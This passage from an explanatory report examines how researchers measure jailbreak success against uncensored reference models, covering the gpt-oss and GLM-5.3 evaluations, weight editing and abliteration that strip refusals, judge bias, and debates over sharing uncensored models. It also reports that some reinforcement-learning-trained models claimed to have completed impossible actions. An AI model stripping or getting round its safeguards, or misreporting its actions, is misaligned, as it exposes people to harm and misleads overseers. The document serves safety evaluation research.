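OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk threshold in biology and cybersecurity, so a version of gpt-oss that did no better than o3 would probably be below it too. The researchers used a helpful-only o3 for the biology comparison and the public version, which refused only 0.7% of the time, for cybersecurity. They did not train o3 for maximum ability, but o3's weights were not public, so an attacker could not have done so either. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran external tests and found that the strengthened gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 overall.

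The comparison with other open-weight models is less even. Wallace and colleagues did not give DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking the same extra training, so they underestimated what an attacker could get from these models. They also had to use jailbreaks to get the models to answer the long-form biology questions, which may have made the answers worse. Both differences favour gpt-oss, so its small lead probably overstates how much its release added to what attackers already had. This supports OpenAI's conclusion that the added risk was small.

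The researchers also used refusal-free versions to study the effect of training data. They had roughly halved several biology-related collections in gpt-oss's pretraining data, but OpenAI's o4-mini was trained without the same reduction. With refusals trained out of both, the two models performed similarly in biology. The filtering had apparently made little difference, which refusals might have hidden in an ordinary test of the released models. Casper and colleagues note that other researchers have had more success with filtering, so the result may depend on how the developer filters the data.

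"Worst case" describes the study's aim better than its result. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools basic, and that more pretraining might have added missing knowledge. An attacker could also simply try again. To estimate how much this would help on the professional-level security puzzles, they added an exponent, α, to the usual formula for repeated attempts:

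chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

The exponent α accounts for attempts that fail for the same reason. If α is below 1, each repeat helps less than an independent attempt would. gpt-oss would need an estimated 367 attempts to reach 75%. An attacker searching public code on a private computer could make that many attempts, but hundreds of failures on a live system would probably attract attention.

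### GLM-5.3 with and without its refusals

A year later, the cybersecurity results for open-weight models looked very different. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, in which Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues found that Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks by itself. They compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to trusted users five months earlier because of similar abilities.

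*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) compares GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview on two sets of tasks. In ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known browser flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On 100 tasks involving other software, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%. Chance could easily explain both differences. The previous model, GLM-5.2, which CAISI had tested for refusals and detail, scored zero on the second set.

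Anthropic also measured how much GLM-5.3's refusals would hinder an attacker. The released model refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests. After Anthropic edited the weights, the model refused 2 to 12%, with no loss of accuracy on science questions. The edit required about $4,400 of computing, so the uncensored version of this model is a realistic example of what an attacker could use.

In a separate set of simulated scenarios, Anthropic tried three ways around GLM-5.3's refusals, 50 times each per variant. The model complied 64% of the time under the least effective method and 100% under the most effective, which was the edited version. Fasano and colleagues report that the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. But according to Vonk, Anthropic could try only one of the three on Claude, because the other two need control over the model that its public interface does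 not allow. The difference in results is therefore partly due to who has access to the weights, and is weaker evidence of which model has the stronger trained refusals.

The benchmark scores also don't measure how much a skilled person can add. One of Anthropic's researchers had GLM-5.3 examine a popular browser for a day, and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack, which Anthropic reported to the browser's developers. A 4% success rate gives little reason to expect this result. The researcher chose the target and had expertise that many attackers lack, so the session shows what the model can do with a skilled user, but not how often it would succeed.

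### Three scores for one model

CAISI had published its own assessment of GLM-5.3 twelve days earlier. It found the model to be the strongest open-weight one in cybersecurity, but about four months behind the best US models. Z.ai had also published results, which Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. The scores on ExploitBench differ greatly:

| Tester | How it counted success | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
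|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Complete attacks, as a share of all attempts | 12.2% | Mythos Preview, 13.7% |
| Z.ai | Its own reported score | 54.4% | Mythos 5, 78.0% |
| CAISI | Best of three attempts, with credit for partial progress | 61.1% | Best US model, 100% |

Most of the apparent disagreement comes from differences in scoring and in which model GLM-5.3 was compared with. Anthropic used a five-month-old model, which makes GLM-5.3 look nearly equal, while CAISI used the strongest US model it had. Both tested the US models with their safeguards off, as Vonk points out, so the comparisons measure ability and don't show what an ordinary customer could get those models to do.

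In another test, the security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though still behind the leading models.

Vonk notes that Anthropic sells a competing product and benefits if people conclude that open models are dangerous, which is a reason to check the evaluation. The results from CAISI and Irregular support its central finding that GLM-5.3 is unusually capable for an open model, but give less support to the suggestion that it has nearly caught up.

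Measuring what a model can do also doesn't show how much harm people will do with it. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that by October 6, more than a month after the weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. This counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but it is weak evidence about the longer term because attackers rarely disclose their tools and investigations take time.

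### One model under different safeguards

Outsiders cannot edit a closed model's weights to see what its safeguards do. Comparing two releases of the same model with different safeguards is a partial substitute. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos share the same weights, so any difference between their scores under otherwise identical conditions probably comes from their safeguards.

Tests on harmless tasks show how much the safeguards reduce a model's usefulness to ordinary users. In Anthropic's results for version 5.1, Fable scored 5.1 percentage points below Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks done through a computer's command line. According to *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), the cybersecurity safeguards caused this loss on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

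Comparing Fable and Mythos on harmful requests is more complicated, because Fable sometimes passes a request to another model. When a filter flagged a task in Fable 5, the system sent it to Claude Opus 4.8. As paddo points out, every successful attack in the Fable 5.1 attack tests ran on the fallback model. If one of those answers had less detail than an answer from Mythos, the reason could be the fallback model's lower ability, so an evaluator needs to know which model wrote each answer.

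Mythos is also a poor stand-in for a helpful-only model, since it keeps its trained refusals. A full set of versions would allow an evaluator to separate the effects:

| Versions compared | Main difference | What the comparison can show |
|---|---|---|
| Fable and Mythos | Outer safeguards | How much harmful help the filters stop, and how much harmless work they disrupt |
| Mythos and a helpful-only version | Trained refusals | How much the model withholds when the filters are off |
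| A helpful-only version and one trained further for harm | Added ability | How far the helpful-only score falls short of a stronger attacker's |

The second comparison is the least controlled, because a helpful-only version may come from an earlier stage of training. For closed models, the third applies mostly to the developer or to an attacker who steals the weights.

### Which version a system card tests

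A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. For the system card covering Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose which version to test based on what it wanted to measure. It used Mythos 5.1 to measure underlying ability, Fable 5.1 to see what public users would get, and helpful-only versions for some of the risk tests. It also gave outside evaluators versions with harmlessness training, versions without it, or both.

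These tests influence which safeguards the public version gets. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It then released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. In the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic had reached a similar judgement with less confidence than for previous models, and thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Testing Fable alone could not have supported either judgement, because the results would have reflected both the model's ability and the effect of the filters.

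Cybersecurity tests normally run without the public product's safeguards, which carries a risk. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in tests built by an outside partner. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. A scan of other records found no other incidents as serious.

### The same model, other models or a search engine

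People often say a harmful answer gives an attacker "uplift", or extra help, without saying what they are comparing it with. At least three baselines are common. Comparing the model with the same model without safeguards shows how well the safeguards work. Comparing it with other available models shows what it adds to what an attacker could already use. Comparing a person who uses the model with one who has only a search engine shows how much difference language models make to the task at all.

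In the sourdough example, suppose a jailbroken answer covers 8 of the 12 points in the rubric:

| Baseline | Points | What it suggests about the jailbroken answer |
|---|---|---|
| The same model without safeguards | 8 | The jailbreak has recovered as much detail as the model gives freely |
| Another model that anyone can download | 9 | The baker could already have got a fuller answer elsewhere |
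| A person with a search engine | 3 | The answer is far more detailed than the baker could have managed alone |

The first row should alarm a developer responsible for the safeguards. The second might reassure someone deciding whether to release the model, and the third would matter most to someone asking whether AI has made sourdough easier.

The gpt-oss results show the same contrast. Strengthening the model raised its score on the long-form biology questions from zero to above the expert level. That gain looks alarming compared with the released model but minor compared with the three other open-weight models, whose scores were within the margin of error of the strengthened version's. For OpenAI to rate biological risk "High," a model must give novices meaningful help beyond what they could do without it, which is closer to the search-engine baseline. Wallace and colleagues instead compared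 the model with other models and with experts. To measure help to novices directly, researchers would have to give one group of novices the model and another only the internet, then compare how well they did on a safe version of the task.

### When the baseline moves

The best available alternative can change within weeks. In July 2026, US and UK government testers evaluated the open-weight model Kimi K3, which CAISI found to be stronger than GLM-5.2. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, reached it on an average of 20. At that time, a jailbreak that unlocked this ability in a closed model would have given an attacker something Kimi K3 apparently could not. When GLM-5.3's weights were released the following month, the same jailbreak became less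 useful to an attacker, even if the closed model and its safeguards stayed the same.

Anthropic published a draft scale that rates a cybersecurity jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could put it to use, and how easily an attacker could find it. If the first rating is zero, the jailbreak gets the lowest severity level, whatever the other ratings would have been.

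Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw before any other tool could, it would have given an attacker a real advantage. If a model did the same work to find it today, an attacker would gain nothing, because every scanner already detects it.

This is a sensible way to decide which jailbreaks need urgent attention, but it can't show whether a safeguard works. A filter that fails completely would still get the lowest severity level if the information it let through was freely available.

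Measuring only against other models can also hide a gradual increase in risk. Suppose a person with a search engine can cover 3 points of the sourdough rubric, and five successive open-weight models cover 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. Each developer could truthfully say its model added only one point to what was already available, yet together the releases would have added five. Wallace and colleagues warn about this in their own study, and recommend that developers consider a model's absolute risk as well as what it adds to existing models. The concern is greater for open weights because, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out, a developer can't recall copies that people have downloaded.

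## When does the comparison mislead?

A relative score depends on the reference model as much as on the answer being tested, so a badly chosen reference can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. The score can also mislead when the reference answer is false, when related models write and grade the answers, or when the model being tested acts through tools instead of writing text.

### Weak references and strong ones

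Suppose a jailbroken answer gets 5 points on the 12-point sourdough rubric. What an evaluator reports depends on how well the uncensored model did:

| Average of the reference answers | Relative detail of the jailbroken answer | Points needed for half detail | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 3 | Passes |
| 8 | 62.5% | 4 | Passes |
| 11 | 45% | 6 | Fails |

The jailbroken answer is the same in every row, but it looks like a complete failure of the safeguards when compared with the weak reference and a partial success when compared with the strong one.

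Keeping the rubric fixed in the table is a simplification. Evaluators usually write the rubric from the reference model's answers, so a weaker reference model would also lead to a different rubric. That rubric would omit any point missing from the model's answers, and a better answer would get no credit for making it.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) used one model's answers to multiple-choice questions as the answer key for other models. The key overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because shared mistakes counted as correct, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones, because they got no credit for correctly answering questions the first model had got wrong. Scoring against an outdated reference can therefore exaggerate how dangerous a newer model is and also give no credit for its best information, and the final percentage doesn't show which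 error is larger.

*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of reference matters when a benchmark compares many models with a single one. The study used 750 ordinary requests, 22 models and five judges, and made each model the reference in turn. Replacing the best reference with the worst lowered the benchmark's correlation with people's ranking of the models by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge. The gap between the best and worst judges was 0.18, so the reference mattered at least as much as the judge.

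The strongest and weakest models both made poor references. OpenAI's o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 requests, so those results couldn't show how the other models compared with one another. A half-detail threshold, which passes an answer with at least half the reference's points, can fail in the same way. Jailbroken answers scoring 2 and 5 points would both pass against a reference that averages 4 and both fail against one that averages 11, so neither reference would distinguish them.

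Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend using a natural baseline where one exists. For an evaluator testing safeguards, that baseline is the same model without them. Someone ranking models from several companies has no natural baseline and should choose a reference of middling ability, then replace it as the models improve. Publishing the raw points beside the percentage would also help, because readers could recalculate the percentage with another reference.

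### Uncensored versions of the same model can differ

Matching the reference to the model under test still leaves a choice between different uncensored versions. Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, made three from each of two small models, using fine-tuning on harmful answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance, and abliteration. All three versions scored near the top of a five-point harmfulness scale, but they would make very different references. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

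| Version | School mathematics correct | Compliant answers that passed validation | Accepted false premises about things that do not exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.9% | 93.3% | 16.0% |
| Abliterated | 77.0% | 77.4% | 12.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 77.5% | 82.4% | 97.0% |
| Fine-tuned on harmful answers | 2.4% | 67.1% | 98.3% |

An automated check validated whether compliant answers had real harmful content. The original model complied with only 23% of the requests, so its 93.3% validation rate covers a smaller and perhaps easier set. The abliterated Qwen model accepted 75.5% of the false premises, up from 60.8% before editing, even though abliteration looks like the safest choice here. Kabir and Tiganj trained each version only once and could not fully match the training settings, so the table is better evidence that versions vary than that one method is best.

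The version trained by reinforcement learning is a particularly misleading reference because it kept its general ability and answered almost anything. If a question has no true answer, this model will probably invent one, and a jailbroken model that responds "I don't know" will look as though its safeguards are still blocking an answer. Fifty more steps of training cut false acceptances from 97% to 2%, while compliance with harmful requests fell only from 81% to 76%. Evaluators could detect this problem by adding a few questions about invented things to the checks they run before adopting a reference.

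### Fluent answers that are false

Mei, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"*, argued that evaluators were counting many fabricated answers as successful jailbreaks. Human experts reviewed 200 answers and judged 90 genuinely harmful. The HarmBench classifier flagged 110, of which 40 were false alarms. The researchers' own system, which also checked coherence, facts and whether code ran, flagged 79, of which 11 were false alarms, and missed about as many harmful answers as the classifier. Half of the answers were to questions the researchers had written to expose this weakness, so the classifier may do better elsewhere.

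Their fact-checker was itself an uncensored model, because ordinary models tended to avoid the dangerous material. It compared answers with experts' notes where these existed and otherwise relied on its own knowledge. The researchers acknowledged that it could be wrong. Without the notes, it can pass a false answer if it has learned the same falsehood.

When language models are wrong, they often make the same mistake. In one dataset that Kim and colleagues analysed, 71 models answered 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. A jailbroken answer is therefore fairly likely to earn points for repeating a mistake in the reference. A more accurate reference makes fewer mistakes, but the model under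 test is more likely to share the ones that remain.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes that consistency checks will not find every shared error, because models that are consistently wrong never contradict themselves.

Even a good judge may not notice that the reference is false. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told 13 models to grade against whatever reference they received. When the wrong answers were plausible, GPT-5 graded according to them at least 98% of the time. When they were implausible, GPT-4o did so only 50% of the time on science questions, apparently because it relied on what it had learned in training.

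Following the reference was correct for that study's purpose. But if an evaluator's reference is flawed, a judge that follows it reliably will repeat its plausible mistakes, and a less reliable judge may replace it with its own beliefs. Having the judge answer the question first doesn't remove the problem. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that this helps when the judge's answer is right but leads it to penalise correct answers when its own is wrong.

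*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) suggests that a plausible but wrong answer may deter a novice more than a refusal, because it makes the novice more confident while directing their effort to an approach that won't work. A scoring method that doesn't distinguish true answers from false ones would count that answer as a failed safeguard.

### What experts can check

The chemistry study that planted mistakes in good answers also tested a replacement for the rubric, described in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*. A language model divides a task into three or four subgoals and compares the answer with a reference on each. This method lowered the score for 50.9% of the planted mistakes, nearly five times the rubric's share, and its judgments matched the chemical weapons experts' on 88% of their comparisons, versus 75% for the rubric.

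That is a large improvement, but about half of the mistakes still had no effect on the score. The experts compared answers on only four tasks, and the grader was a jailbroken model that sometimes invented faults. So an evaluator still needs specialists to read some of the harmful answers before claiming that they are accurate.

The specialists should not know which model wrote each answer or whether it had safeguards. Removing names isn't enough to hide this, because a jailbroken answer may be written as a story or in code. Rewriting every answer in plain prose would hide its origin but could also fix or introduce mistakes, so someone should compare a sample of the rewritten answers with the originals.

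Experts can also set the grading standard before any model answers. For the gpt-oss tests, Wallace and colleagues used long-form biology questions with detailed rubrics, built with the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific. They also used another 70 questions on knowledge that only a few experts have. A language model graded the long-form answers, so some of the grades could still have been wrong.

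### When related models write, answer and judge

If one company's models write the reference answer, turn it into a rubric, produce the jailbroken answer and grade it, they may use similar wording and give weight to the same details. A jailbroken answer could then score well partly because it resembles what a related model would have written.

Models acting as judges can favour answers from their own model family even when the names are hidden. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked eight anonymous answers to medical questions. On average, judges ranked the two answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did.

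Rubrics may reduce this bias, but the evidence is mixed. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that it persisted even with objective criteria, though it was much weaker than when judges chose between two answers. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found no sign of it, as each judge's average scores for two families' answers differed by no more than 0.012. That study included only one model from each family, so its evidence that the bias is generally absent is weaker than the other studies' evidence that it exists.

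It can also be hard to tell whether a judge model is related to the model it scores. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges usually favour models trained on text the judge itself generated. An uncensored community model built on one company's weights may have learned its style from another company's model, so a judge from either company could be related to it.

If an evaluator compares a safeguarded model with its own uncensored version, family favouritism probably raises both scores and largely cancels out. When the evaluator compares companies, the bias remains, and the company whose model supplied the reference would seem to have the weaker safeguards, because its jailbroken answers would match the rubric better than a competitor's equally useful answers.

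Using judges from several model families is a sensible precaution, and in the study of rubrics, a majority vote of five judges reduced the bias. It helps less when the judges lack the same knowledge. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that the errors of judges from different companies were about as closely correlated as those of judges from the same company. In up to 28% of its comparisons, two systems differed significantly when every vote was counted as independent evidence, but not when the analysis accounted for several judges voting on the same answer.

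Changing the type of judge may not reduce errors much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that general language models repeated nearly all of a specialised decision model's confident errors. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring the error separately for each pairing of judge and tested model, using answers whose correctness is known.

### More than one good answer

Bakers can let sourdough rise overnight in a refrigerator or for a few hours in a warm kitchen. If all the reference answers use the refrigerator, a good warm-kitchen recipe will lose points for its times and temperatures. Collecting five answers from one model may not prevent this, because the model may use the same method each time, and Anthropic's procedure normally drops details that appear in only one or two answers.

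References from several unrelated models are more likely to cover different methods, but the scores need to be combined carefully. If the warm-kitchen recipe gets 9 out of 12 on a warm-kitchen rubric and 3 out of 12 on a refrigerator rubric, its average of 6 makes a good recipe look mediocre. Taking the higher score is fairer, although every extra rubric gives a padded answer another chance to score points.

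Comparing subgoals avoids some of this difficulty because different methods often share intermediate aims. In the chemistry study, the subgoals had to be common to all the reference answers, and the final score averaged several comparisons. On a scale from 0 to 8, where 4 meant equal to the references, published procedures for harmless chemicals scored 4.6, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 2.6 and Llama 3.3 70B 0.8. The old rubrics had rated the published procedures and Llama's answers equally. The new method can use imperfect references because it compares how well the answers handle a subgoal, so an answer can score above the reference.

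### Agents that act through tools

A comparison of written answers may be a poor guide to what a model will do as an agent, for example when it can send messages or change files. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* gave the same harmful requests to eight open-weight models in conversation and with tools. All eight refused less often with tools, by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points.

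In conversation, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-12B each refused about 94% of the requests. When given tools and told to act, Gemma refused 78% and Llama less than 10%. An evaluator reading only their written replies would have judged them equally well safeguarded, although Llama was close to uncensored as an agent. Making the tools visible lowered refusals in all eight models, even when they were told to reply in conversation.

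Some of the gap could come from the measurements. The researchers used a language model to judge the written replies, but for the tools they searched the output for calls to the relevant functions. A call shows that the model tried to act, but not that the action would have achieved anything. If there is no call, the model may have declined or may not have worked out what to do. Transcripts can also overstate what a model did. The models that Kabir and Tiganj trained by reinforcement learning claimed to have completed actions that were impossible for them.

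The best way to tell whether a model completed a harmful task is to check the state of the test environment afterwards. If the task is to cancel a rival bakery's flour order in a simulated ordering system, the evaluator should check whether the order is gone, whatever the model reports. A similar but harmless task, such as cancelling the baker's own order, tests ability. A model that reliably completes the harmless task but never cancels the rival's order is probably unwilling. If a model fails at both, the evaluator has learned little about its willingness.

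An uncensored version should also attempt both tasks, with the same tools and time limit. If it too fails to cancel the rival's order, the harmful task may be harder than its harmless counterpart. This mismatch is common because real attacks often have to get past someone who is trying to stop them, which is hard to build into a harmless task.

### Unequal attempts and uneven errors

Comparisons also go wrong when one side gets more attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a published result in which one jailbreak succeeded on 89% of requests and another on 31%. The first figure used the best of 392 answers to each request, while the second used a single answer. They also sampled 50 answers to each request from Llama 2 7B with no jailbreak, and at least one answer succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in an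 earlier study of the same model had reached 88%, though with a different judge.

The same mistake is easy to make when scoring detail. Suppose 20 jailbroken bread answers average 4 points, the best of them scores 8, and the uncensored model's answers average 8. Comparing the best jailbroken answer with the uncensored average gives 100%, while comparing the two averages gives 50%. An attacker may well try 20 times and keep the best answer, so the best score is worth knowing, but it should be compared with the best of 20 answers from the uncensored model.

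Repeated sampling shows how uncertain the reference is. In the original bread example, the five uncensored answers scored 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. Their average is 8, but with so few answers the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 to 10. A candidate with 5 points could therefore have from 50% to 83% of the model's usual detail. With 50 answers and the same spread, the range would be 59% to 66%.

Collecting more answers to each question can't make up for having too few questions. Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimate that it would take between 1,012 and 1,372 questions, depending on the reference, to detect a small difference between two models, where one wins 55% of the comparisons that aren't ties. Their calculation concerns a different type of score, but it suggests that the eight or ten questions in Anthropic's tests are far too few to rank similar models.

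The comparison can also mislead when the questions aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten supposedly prohibited requests about politics in one collection and found only one whose answer would clearly break the policy. A safeguarded model may answer the others as fully as an uncensored one would, and the comparison would then wrongly suggest that its safeguards had failed.

Judges can add a bias that larger samples do not reduce. Let α be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the measured rate will be:

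measured rate = tα + f(1 − α)

Suppose that half the answers from each of two models are real successes, and that the judge is right 80% of the time on both. If t is 0.76 and f is 0.16 for one model, its measured rate is 46%. If they are 0.90 and 0.30 for the other, its measured rate is 60%. The models are equally safe, but one looks considerably worse. Uneven errors are likely when an evaluator compares plain uncensored answers with jailbroken ones in odd formats, so people should label a sample of each. With good estimates of t and f, the evaluator can correct the rate:

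α = (measured rate − f) ÷ (t − f)

This correction gives 50% for both models. It becomes unreliable when t and f are close, because the judge then barely distinguishes successes from failures.

Harmless tasks with known answers can expose other biases, and they can be used to test the scoring method as well as to measure a jailbreak tax. Anyone can repeat such a test because it contains nothing dangerous to publish. But harmless tasks would not reveal the deliberate errors that Panfilov and colleagues found in harmful answers, so experts still need to read a sample of those answers.

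## Is it right to make, use and share uncensored models for research?

Researchers can use an existing uncensored model, make a new one, store or publish a model's harmful answers, or release its weights. These acts carry very different risks, and a good reason for one may not justify another. For example, an evaluator measuring how much detail a jailbreak recovers needs an uncensored model's answers but doesn't need to share the model.

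| Act | Main risk | Can the researcher undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Using an existing uncensored model | Harmful answers leak, or distress the people who read them | Yes, by deleting the model and its answers |
| Making a new one | Someone leaks or steals the weights | Yes, as long as nobody else has a copy |
| Storing or publishing harmful answers | Someone acts on the answers | Only while they remain private |
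| Releasing the weights | Anyone can ask the model anything | No |

Publishing an uncensored model's answers usually does less damage than releasing its weights, because the answers cover only the questions the evaluator asked. An exception is when researchers publish the answers with experts' accuracy ratings. Uncensored models mix correct information with plausible mistakes that a novice can't easily spot, and the ratings show the novice which answers are accurate.

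### How many models are public

Most public uncensored models are on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models. In July 2026, it had more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Much of the growth came from abliterated models, which increased from about 600 in 2024 to over 6,000 by May 2026, according to Huo Jingnan's NPR report *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WYSU, 2026).

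Lin and colleagues made the most detailed count of uncensored models for their 2025 study of cybercrime. Hugging Face had 700,000 models and each took at least ten minutes to install, so installing them all for testing would have taken more than 13 years. Instead, they collected 17,104 likely candidates, mostly by searching for words such as "uncensored", and mapped which models and training data each was built from. A model built from an uncensored model and toxic data is probably uncensored too, so they trained a classifier on this map, using 1,218 models whose developers' descriptions indicated they were uncensored and 1,218 whose descriptions mentioned safety training.

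The classifier labelled 11,598 models uncensored. The researchers gave 84 of them 55 harmful prompts. On average, these models avoided stock refusal phrases 69% of the time, compared with 23% for 22 safeguarded models. The labels are therefore informative, but many of these models still refuse often.

About three-quarters of the 11,598 models were compressed copies, which people make to run models on cheaper hardware. The total also includes base models. The lower figure for 2026 includes only tagged models, so it does not show that the supply has shrunk.

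### What people do with them

Lin and colleagues found 52 web services running on 98 of the models. Of these, 37 offered sexual role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. The researchers also searched 16,106 listings from three underground forums and found 32 that involved uncensored models. Some advertised services, and in others experienced users taught newcomers to build their own.

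This is good evidence that criminals use uncensored models, but not of how much harm results. The researchers counted medical advice as a malicious function and classed all sexual role-play as cybercriminal. Some of the role-play involved child sexual abuse, but much of the rest may be lawful. Of 229 open-source applications built on these models, they judged only 14 malicious.

Better figures are hard to get because people run the models on their own computers, where no developer can see the requests, so the evidence is mostly anecdotal. WYSU reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. Samuel Hunter, a counterterrorism researcher at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, worries less about the information than about the encouragement, because some abliterated models respond to violent plans with cheerful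 enthusiasm. A rubric that counts points of information would not measure this kind of harm.

### What Hugging Face allows

Hugging Face prohibits content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code, according to the archived text in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. Whether an uncensored model breaks these rules depends on what counts as "designed".

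In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed an edited version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had advertised for offensive cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker reports that another edited GLM-5.3 by the same person stayed up, although users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Other people's models that were openly marketed for attacks also stayed up. Hugging Face did not respond when asked why it had removed one and not the others.

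According to its *Synthetic Media and AI Tools*, the code-sharing site GitHub also considers a project's marketing, configuration and documentation. Judging projects by their marketing discourages people from advertising to criminals, but it doesn't change what the weights can do. An uploader could describe the same file as a reference model for safety research, perhaps sincerely, and it would be just as useful to an attacker.

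Hugging Face can also act without removing a model. Its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* lists making a high-risk model less visible, asking its owner to control who can download it, and asking the owner to make it private. Another option is a tag that shows visitors a warning they can click past. Lin and colleagues found the tag on only 16.5% of the uncensored models they identified.

eSafety's *Log 200 Document Set* (2026) explains that Australian standards require sites that distribute models to enforce policies against material involving sexual abuse or terrorism and respond to users' reports. After Australia's online safety regulator raised concerns, Hugging Face changed its terms. Uploaders must now take steps to reduce the risk that people will misuse their content to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*.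 This makes it harder to share a reference model, because an edit that suppresses refusal in general also weakens it on these subjects. The uploader would need some other protection, such as approving each user.

A model taken down from one site may still be available on another. Users moved more than 5,000 image models to Hugging Face after another site banned the models, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Lin and colleagues found a third of the uncensored language models they studied on at least one of five other platforms. Removal still makes a model harder to find, which probably matters more to a casual user than to a determined one.

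### Censorship, research tool or gift to criminals?

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a popular tool for removing refusals from language models, calls the training that makes models refuse "censorship". He told NPR that AI models are tools for processing and retrieving information, much like search engines, and that some criminals will inevitably use them. He also objects to a few large companies deciding what everyone else may ask. He argues that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, they will keep their power forever.

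This argument has some merit, because safeguarded models do refuse harmless requests and large companies do keep helpful-only models for themselves. But it supports making models that discuss controversial subjects freely much more than it supports removing refusals about weapons. The comparison with a search engine also fails for a model such as GLM-5.3, which can carry out a cyberattack as well as describe one.

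Researchers have a narrower case for uncensored models. Without one as a baseline, they can't tell a working safeguard from an incapable model. Zhao and Dong released their uncensored models for this reason. Casper and colleagues make a related point about open weights in general, noting that the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier. *AI's ‘Abliteration’ Problem Is Bigger Than China* (Wright, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that a broad community with access to the weights makes effective safeguards easier to build. Nvidia has a commercial interest in open models, just as Anthropic and OpenAI, which did not endorse Huang's letter, have one in closed models.

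Security experts who object mostly worry about mass distribution. Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but distinguishes this from offering the resulting models to everyone without restriction. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, calls abliterated models "certainly problematic" because they give advanced abilities to anyone, whatever their intentions. Neither objection applies to a researcher who keeps an uncensored model private. SC Media reports that some security companies value the models for simulating attacks, while others would rather fine-tune existing models.

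Andrew Arditi, who led the 2024 research behind abliteration, told Stokel-Walker, "I honestly feel a bit torn." In their paper, Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that their method made it slightly easier to remove refusals. They thought it would not substantially change the risk of open models, because fine-tuning could already remove refusals. Abliterated models have since come to outnumber models uncensored in other ways. The simpler method evidently changed what people made, but nobody has measured its effect on how much harm they did.

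### Does one more release matter?

People who release an uncensored model can argue that it adds little risk, because thousands are already available. This is often true for a small, older model. Someone who wants an uncensored version can usually find several, or make one on a cheap laptop with an automated tool.

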